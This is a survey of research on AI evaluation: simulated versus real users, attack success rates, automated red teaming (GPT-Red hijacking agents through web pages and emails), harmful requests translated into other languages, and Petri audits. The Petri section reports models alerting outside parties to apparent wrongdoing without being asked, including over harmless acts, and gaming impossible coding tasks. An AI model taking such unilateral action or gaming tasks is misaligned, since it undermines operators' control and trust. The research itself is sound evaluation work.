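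Li and colleagues tried the method on records of people working with coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 types of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of containing a new type. When they used an imperfect automatic judge and checked only some of its decisions, they had to check only 896 sessions but needed 8,943 in total.

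Rare harms require far more testing. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who tests 10,000 typical ones has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a modest, fixed set of tests can provide good evidence of safety for common harms, but that no feasible number of such tests can do so for harms below a certain frequency. Kaur examined eight sets of evaluations and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms. A red teamer can improve the odds of finding rare harms by looking for situations in which an unsafe system would fail and a safe one would not.

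Li and colleagues' guarantee also requires the developer either to draw tests from the tasks that users will bring or to know how much more or less likely each task is in testing than in use. The method can correct for tasks that are too rare in the tests, within a set limit, but not for tasks that never appear there. A developer who uses simulated users would therefore need to know how often real users say and do the same things.

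## How closely simulated users match real ones

A developer can check how closely simulated users match real users by running the same test with both. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026, covering medical advice, customer service and other uses of AI. The simulated users differed from real users in every comparison, but the size of the difference depended heavily on what the researchers measured.

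### Ten medical scenarios

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), was about medical advice. In it, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined being the patient in a written scenario. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind.

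Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on that list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally used at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they repeated the chatbot part with a language model playing the patient, running ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot.

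| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions between models working alone and people using them. It showed no drop in choosing care, although real people using the models did clearly worse than the models alone. People with a chatbot chose the right care about as often as people without one, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

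Simulated scores that are too high could still be useful if simulated users struggled with the same scenarios as people. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts people's score on each scenario from the simulated score. A slope of 1 would mean that the two scores rise by the same amount, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score doesn't help predict people's score. The slopes for the three chatbots were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choosing care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

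These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. The margin of error on the last one is ±0.51, so a moderate relationship is possible, but a slope of 1 is well outside the margin in all six cases.

The simulated users were also much more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated users chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. Running the simulation more often would therefore have changed little, just as repeating a usability inspection does little to reveal the problems that inspectors structurally miss.

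### Facts left out and advice not taken

Information got lost in both directions. First, people did not tell the chatbots enough. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully say.

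Second, people often did not take up a correct suggestion. Fewer than 34.5 percent named a relevant condition in the end, so about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned one did not name any. Correct suggestions were hard to pick out because the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39 percent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

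The model playing the patient was told that it had no medical knowledge, and that it should use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It had the same scenario as the participants, who could reread theirs at any time, but the model and the participants differed in which details they included in their messages. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge, which may still help it pick out the important symptoms and recognise a good suggestion. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation.

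They collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Two tests of newer models don't settle this because neither involved members of the public. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes treated urgent cases as less urgent than they were. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used scripted patients. A fixed script reveals the decisive facts whether or not the chatbot asks for them, so for two cases the researchers added a simulated patient who answered only what the chatbot asked. That removes one unrealistic advantage, but a real patient may also misunderstand the question.

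### Customer service in four countries

Two other teams used τ-bench, a popular test of customer service agents. In each task, a simulated customer has instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent can look up and change orders in a database. It passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and it has given the customer all the required information.

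In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both roles, then picked three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed.

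They summarised the mismatch between people and simulated users as a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users at that level, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A calibration error of 0 means the two rates are the same at every level.

The calibration error uses the absolute difference at each level, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. It was 15.1 percentage points for Americans, even though the agent's overall success rates were fairly close, at 50 percent with simulated users and 45.2 percent with Americans. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time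 with people.

Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that completes a task 15 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of failing it five times in a row. Some of the tasks labelled 0 percent were therefore probably a little easier than that, and a second set of simulated users would also have done better on them. This can't explain the large gap in the middle of the range, though.

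Nor can it explain the differences between groups of people, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results:

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The gap in success widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded at 52.1 percent of tasks for the first group and 33.4 percent for the second, although the second included only 22 people of that age. The gap between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But they recruited by race as well as dialect, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

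Success rates differed less between countries, and those differences were not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the rates ranged from 41.0 percent for the African American Vernacular English group to 49.2 percent for the Standard American English group, with India, Kenya and Nigeria in between. Calibration error was lowest for the Standard American English group, at 13.0, and highest for the African American Vernacular English and Indian groups, at 18.9.

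The simulation also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures and the customer alone for 40 percent. With real people, they blamed the agent alone for 24 percent and the customer alone for 62 percent. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy, when real customers more often needed help avoiding or correcting their own mistakes.

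### Four differences in behaviour

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison between 451 Americans and 31 simulators, which are language models playing the customer. It covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people doing each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

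Their explanation is that most simulators are easier to deal with. They differed from people in four respects:

- **Communication style.** Simulators wrote longer, more polite and more uniform messages.
- **Information.** Simulators gave more details at once, often before the agent had asked.
- **Clarification.** Some simulators expressed far more doubt than people, and others far less.
- **Reaction to errors.** When something went wrong, people complained or repeated themselves, while simulators tended to suggest something else politely.

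In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. A human participant answered the agent's request for identification with just a name and postcode, got an authentication error, tried again with a username, and later did not know which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, politely gave the same name and postcode in full sentences. The agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns.

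The averages show similar differences:

| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

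The researchers got these figures by searching for words and patterns, an approximate method. They also searched every message for reactions to errors, including messages that did not follow an error.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators overall, Zhou and colleagues turned each measure into a similarity score. They doubled the smaller of the two values, divided by the sum of both and multiplied by 100, so identical values would score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48.

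The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each with a maximum of 100. Four are the averages for the behaviours above. The fifth shows how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings, and the sixth is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) ÷ 6 = 76.0

People also differ from each other, so the index was 92.7 rather than 100 when the researchers compared their three groups of participants with one another.

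Calibration is an exception to the general gap between simulated and real users. The human groups had a calibration error of 8.1 points relative to each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.6, and Qwen3-Next-80B had 8.7. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 60.3 and 61.9 on the overall index, among the lowest, because they did not behave much like people.

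A simulator can get the agent's success rate about right while writing messages that no customer would write. Chance may have slightly improved these results, since they are the best of 31. Grouping tasks by difficulty is less likely to have distorted them than in Seshadri and colleagues' study, because Zhou and colleagues based difficulty on the average across all simulators. Someone who only wants to know how often an agent completes this kind of task may be able to use one of these simulators, although finding out which ones were suitable required 451 people.

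The success rate is also questionable. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71 percent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those scored as successes. τ-bench's pass-or-fail score cannot show, for example, that an agent completed most of a request. Both studies calculated calibration error from this score.

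### Trusting an answer and disputing one

Other simulated users have to decide whether to believe an AI system. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with the published results of Rel-A.I., an experiment that Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025. In that experiment, fifty people saw only the beginning of an AI system's answer to a question and decided whether to use the full answer or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI's answers began with confident, moderately confident or hesitant wording.

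People used 83 to 90 percent of the confident answers, depending on the subject, 50 to 60 percent of the moderately confident ones and 6 to 15 percent of the hesitant ones. Mistral Small was the closest simulated user. It used hesitant answers about as often as people did, but only 33 to 53 percent of the confident ones. On average, its rates were off by 22.5 percentage points.

The simulated users were also poor at predicting how much the subject mattered. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculated that repeating the experiment with new people would be off by about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would be off by 4.6. One tiny model was also off by 4.6 because it looked up every answer, so its behavior didn't vary by subject.

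Wang and Hu did not run a new experiment with people, and they had to guess which wording went with which question. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the most capable models might do better.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, did test recent models. The real users came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the user had stated an opinion and the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with it. The simulators read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position:

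| | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna argued as often with an assistant that agreed with it as with one that disagreed. Whether the assistant was right made more difference. Luna objected 16 percent of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct opinion and 58 percent of the time when it endorsed a mistaken one. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after the assistant agreed with part of it. Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong. It used its own knowledge in place of the user's, much as the walkthrough analysts filled in an imagined teacher from their own experience.

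A test for sycophancy can have a simulated user object to an answer to see whether the assistant gives in. If the simulated user objects mainly to wrong answers, the assistant is often right to give in, and the tester learns little about whether it would abandon a correct answer to please someone.

The result is less certain than it appears in the table, because a language model decided which messages counted as objections. Luna also often responded to disagreement by restating its request, and some of those replies were a way of insisting. Huang estimates that counting them would reduce the difference between Luna and real users from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement much as people did, though it objected about twice as often overall. Huang also cites PRISM-X, a 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which effects had similar slopes whether measured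 with people or with simulated versions of them.

### Failed tasks and harm

Bean and colleagues come closest to measuring harm. Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended, and someone who did that with a real brain haemorrhage could die. But no participant was ill, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms differently or call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot.

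The two τ-bench studies measured failed tasks, such as a missed exchange or an unchanged booking. The dialect results in *Lost in Simulation* suggest a possible harm, since a company that used such an agent might give some customers consistently worse service. Wang and Hu measured willingness to use an answer, which is harmful only if the answer is wrong and the subject matters. Huang measured how users reply but not what happens to them.

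A simulator with a low calibration error on returns and refunds may therefore not be good at revealing harm. A customer will probably notice if a refund does not arrive, but a parent who misreads a chatbot's answer about painkillers may be satisfied with the conversation. A simulator that matches people's success rates and ratings could miss that danger.

### Stronger models and better instructions

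More capable models are not reliably better at playing users. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's models improved from an index score of 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. Huang's results for newer models vary just as much, even between two OpenAI models.

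How closely simulated users match real ones can also depend on which aspect of behaviour is compared. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, had ten models play patients and compared them with human actors who had answered the same questions from clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the content of the actors' answers, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer in length. All ten stuck more closely to the clinician's question than the actors did and used fewer fillers and hesitations. Sticking to the question can matter because a patient who wanders off it may mention something important that nobody asked about.

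Developers can also write more detailed instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. In 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty in 13 percent of its messages, up from 7 percent before the new instructions, while people did so in 6 percent. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

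Other attempts had similarly mixed results:

- Seshadri and colleagues told simulated customers to be less polite. Calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians and Kenyans, but got worse for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians.
- They also gave simulated customers a name and city from a particular country. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.
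- Wang and Hu gave a small model called Phi 3.5 mini varied personas. Its average error in how often people use an answer fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.
- Huang showed Luna examples of real users' replies in similar situations. It objected about as often as before to assistants that agreed with it and to those that disagreed.

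Huang had more success by telling Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken opinion, the rate at which Luna objected fell from 57 percent to 41 percent, so it still often corrected the opinions it was supposed to hold. When the assistant wrongly disagreed, Luna objected about as often as before. The instruction also told Luna which behaviour Huang was looking for, so it may not help with behaviour that nobody has thought to mention.

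*VeriSim* (2026) deliberately adds communication problems to simulated patients, which lowered the diagnostic accuracy of the models playing doctors by about 15 to 25 percentage points. Human evaluators rated the conversations' realism 4.05 out of 5 on average, but a conversation can seem realistic without containing the same kinds of mistakes that patients make, or as many of them. The result shows that these models cope badly with poor communication, but it doesn't show how well they would do with real patients.

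The design of a test can make some user behaviour impossible. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the instructions in τ-bench fix what the customer wants, so a simulated customer cannot decide against it. Giving simulated users permission to leave may not be enough to make them behave like real ones. Google researchers told simulated clothes shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, but they still differed noticeably from real shoppers.

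### Training on real conversations

Developers can train a model on what users have written instead of instructing a general-purpose model to behave like a user. Zhou and colleagues included four models trained to simulate users or to sound more human. These models' indices ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, below those of the best general-purpose models. At least three of the four had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was trained on data from these tasks. UserLM-8B sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

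Agents usually do worse with such trained simulators, and researchers disagree about why. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that more realistic simulated users expose weaknesses in assistants that overly cooperative simulated users hide. Zhou and colleagues think agents failed with the specialised models in their study because those models were bad at following the role-play instructions. A lower success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a realistic simulated user and an incompetent one can both make an agent fail.

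Two newer projects report better results from training simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had simulators rate the assistant in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Trained simulators matched the participants' ratings more closely than models that had only received instructions. This shows an improvement in judging conversations, but it does not show that the simulators would have said what the participants said.

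*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with nine other simulated users that were not used in their training. It is not yet known whether this advantage extends to real users.

Judging any of these improvements requires a measure that can detect bad simulator behaviour. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures by planting ten kinds of faults in simulated users, such as accepting broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent over the rest. The measures adapted from each of three earlier studies detected five or six of the ten. Those from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the study behind the User-Sim Index, detected none. They compare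 averages across many conversations, which can stay the same even when individual simulated users pursue the wrong goals.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed their own measures, which detected all ten faults. Since they also chose the faults, this test has the same weakness as planting faults in software to test usability inspectors. They used the new measures to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions. One simulator ranked agents most accurately and a different one behaved most like the users, so a developer may need different simulators to choose between agents and to find out how people will use them.

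## Coverage limits of model-generated red teaming

When language models play attackers instead of ordinary users, developers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing a harmful response. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15 percent.

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work, much as the validity of a usability inspection is the share of predicted problems that turn out to be real. Unlike thoroughness, neither measure accounts for the problems that were missed. If all 200 attempts concern weapons and fraud, the rate will be the same whether or not the chatbot also gives parents dangerous answers about painkillers.

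### What an attack success rate depends on

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. It treats each rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as a harmful response, which goals the attacker pursues and what the attacker is allowed to do. Two rates that differ in these respects may therefore be estimates of different things.

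One such difference is the number of attempts an attacker gets. Most studies count goals rather than individual attempts, and a goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a request gets a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, the expected success rate rises from 1 percent with one attempt to about 98 percent (1 − 0.99³⁹²) with 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a new attack method had scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, while the older one had a single response. They also gave a model 160 undisguised requests, and 83 percent succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of 17 attack methods had scored 88 percent against the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

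Both ways of counting can be useful. The chance of at least one success across repeated attempts matters for a persistent attacker, but a person with an ordinary question usually asks once, so the chance on a single attempt is more relevant.

Judge models also make mistakes, which can make two equally safe systems look different. For single attempts, the expected result is:

expected success rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

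Here α is the true share of attempts that produce a harmful response, t is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful responses half of the time, with a judge that is right about 80 percent of each system's responses. Their figures imply the error rates in this table:

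| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful responses (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful responses flagged (t) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Harmless responses flagged (f) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Measured attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With the same judge error rates, the measured rates would have been 0.16 and 0.30 even if neither system had produced anything harmful. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice. Their judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

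Even a perfect judge can't make up for badly chosen goals. Chu and colleagues compiled the 160 requests mentioned above, which were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. They reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on requests about political activities, over 80 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A high success rate on such requests mostly shows that the system answers harmless questions.

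According to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, most earlier work on automated attackers sets no goal more specific than eliciting undesirable responses, so the judge determines what the attacker learns to look for. An attacker might then learn only to make the target use profanity, even if the judge can recognise other kinds of harm.

These problems affect rates but don't invalidate individual discoveries. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming meant only to collect examples of harmful behaviour, since one genuine example proves that the behaviour can occur.

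### What automated attackers do better

When the goals are fixed, automated attackers now often outperform people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual approaches on the same challenges. Automated approaches had higher success rates on most of them, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

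OpenAI has since trained a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which learned to hijack AI agents through material the agents read, such as web pages and emails (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did about as well as the people when it had to submit an attack without testing it first, and better when it could practise on the target. GPT-Red did better still.

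OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks from the competition worked when the researchers replayed them against GPT-5.6. That is a good result for automation, but people had written those attacks for earlier models and might have found new ones if they had been able to practise on GPT-5.6.

Human and automated attackers are hard to compare exactly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract both experts and beginners, so the average success rate understates what a skilled person can do. GPT-Red did better than the average competitor, but it may not do better than the best one. An automated attacker may also make thousands of times as many attempts as a person, so it can look inefficient even if it finds more weaknesses in less time.

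GPT-Red also had a tightly defined task. The researchers supplied the goals, such as leaking private data or running untrusted code, and let GPT-Red change only one item or a limited set of files that the target would read. Attacks that broke these rules earned no reward. This prevented cheating, but training therefore never rewarded GPT-Red for finding a danger outside the threat model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

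### Gaikwad's argument about threat models

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects to the conclusion that automation makes human evaluators dispensable. Contests like these measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that developers wrote in advance, and Gaikwad argues in three steps that this leaves an important gap:

1. A threat model reflects the people who wrote it. Today's benchmarks mostly assume English, British and American law, and Western institutions.
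2. Tests built from a threat model rarely reveal harms that it leaves out.
3. Automated attackers do not add the missing harms by searching harder, because noticing a missing category usually takes familiarity with a place where that harm occurs.

Gaikwad finds the same pattern in older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that thieves had exploited faulty software, careless installation and human procedures, and had almost never broken the mathematics. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

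These cases show that a careful test can miss an important danger for decades. Gaikwad adds that in each case the remedy came from people outside the original community. A few chosen examples cannot show that insiders always fail to notice what they have left out, but they make the concern more plausible.

Gaikwad cites MM-ART, an automated method, to support the claim that left-out harms rarely surface. MM-ART found up to 195 percent more safety failures in longer non-English conversations than in single English exchanges. That comparison changes both language and conversation length, so it does not isolate the effect of language.

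Gaikwad's own experiment does hold the length constant. Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered them in all six languages, and another small model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests for copyrighted text because they turned out to measure ability, since the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba.

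For the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. It gave 5 in Tagalog, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent) across those five languages.

Gaikwad calls this an existence proof and acknowledges most of its weaknesses. The experiment involved only one model, and machine translation may have changed the meaning of some requests. In a partial check, keeping only the requests that two translation systems rendered similarly changed each language's rate by no more than 2.4 percentage points.

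The more serious weakness is that nobody checked the labels. Six of the seven Yoruba answers labelled unsafe came from one group of 25 requests, and no Yoruba speaker had read them. By the formula for judge error, even if every answer were safe, a labelling model that wrongly flagged 9 percent of non-English answers and no English ones would produce about the same result.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Gaikwad calculates a probability of 0.0013 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but the test treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are 75 requests in five translations each. If the model handles a request badly in Hindi, it may well handle it badly in Bengali too.

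Even if all 35 answers were harmful, the experiment would support the claim that English tests miss some failures, but not that automation cannot find them. All 75 harms were already on an English list, so the experiment added languages, not new kinds of harm. Once Gaikwad had chosen the languages, software did the translating, questioning and labelling on a laptop in about two hours. Gaikwad recommends dividing the work this way, with people from different backgrounds extending the threat model and automation searching it.

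Gaikwad also names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker limited to an English-centred list of harms finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread at random across languages and countries.
- Reports of harm in other languages reach developers as easily as those in English and lead to repairs as quickly.

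The experiment is a first test of the prediction about random spread, because equal rates in all six languages would have counted against the argument. It does not compare an automated attacker with evaluators who know the places involved.

### Forty-five versions of the same instructions

Developers limit what a red-teaming exercise covers through its instructions as well as its list of harms. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. Some instructions simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others defined several categories of harm and gave criteria for each. Two exercises meant to test the same system for the same kind of harm could have instructions with almost nothing in common.

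The researchers then ran a simulation in which only the instructions varied. They took five real sets of instructions written for people and had a language model adapt each one to three areas of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. They named each harm at three levels of detail, such as physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life through making a particular poison.

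This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Removing failed runs left 20,812 responses for a judge model to score.

The effect of naming a harm more precisely depended on the harm:

| What the instructions named | Loss of autonomy | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
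| General area | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% |
| Narrower category | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| One specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when they were based on a general instruction about physical harm. Only about 5 percent succeeded when the instructions were more specific, because requests about an obviously severe harm triggered refusals. A developer who tested only the specific instructions would have seen the lower rate and learned little about the vaguer requests that got through.

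Surprisingly, defining the harm in the instructions lowered the attack success rate from 18.7 to 15.1 percent. Including worked examples raised it from 14.4 to 21.7 percent. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition sets a boundary and may trigger refusals.

The finding about definitions is tentative. It comes from comparing original instructions that already had definitions with others that did not, rather than from adding or removing definitions. There were only five originals, and they differed in many other ways. The effect was also only just statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.042). If the effect is real, a team that carefully defines the harm it is looking for may find less of it and so make its system appear safer.

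Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". In their statistical model, changing the area of harm typically altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not much less than the 1.31 for changing the target model. They argue that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the system, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions left out.

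The part about ruling out harms follows from logic alone. The simulation supports the broader conclusion only indirectly because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different kinds of harm they revealed. Every version also named at least a general area of harm, so the simulation did not test what an attacker finds when told only to make the AI behave badly, as in some of the reviewed instructions. In such an exercise, the red teamer largely decides which harms to cover.

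### Auditors that invent their own scenarios

Taken literally, Gaikwad's third step is almost true by definition, since an attacker limited to a list cannot go beyond it. But developers can build automated auditors with more freedom, and Anthropic's Petri is a good test of how much more.

Petri's auditor improvises its conversations, which can produce surprises. In Anthropic's 2025 trial with 14 models, some tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Some did so even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Few people would have predicted that, although Anthropic had already described this kind of scenario and its researchers designed the harmless variations.

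People also decide what the auditor will explore. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that researchers brainstorm possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, and write seed instructions. They try these out, read the transcripts and revise the instructions if the auditor does something unintended. Version 2.0 added 70 seeds, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents, and Anthropic invited outsiders to contribute more. In a later Anthropic study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, researchers also thought of the scenarios before running them in Petri.

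A model's average score for deception depends on the proportion of seeds that give it an opportunity to deceive, and Anthropic calls that proportion "largely arbitrary". It therefore recommends using the scores to compare models rather than as absolute rates.

Teams that choose different scoring criteria or seeds could also get different pictures of the same model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) counts 38 criteria in Petri, including how funny the model is. It uses only 8 of them and 101 of the 173 seeds, because the rest were not useful for measuring misalignment.

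The documents given to the auditor can matter as much as its seeds. *Audit tools of the trade* tested Petri on reward hacking, which here meant completing an impossible coding task through an unintended workaround. When the researchers gave the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose for all four auditor-target pairs. In one case, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the increase remained when they gave the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, which described the behaviour and ways to bring it out.

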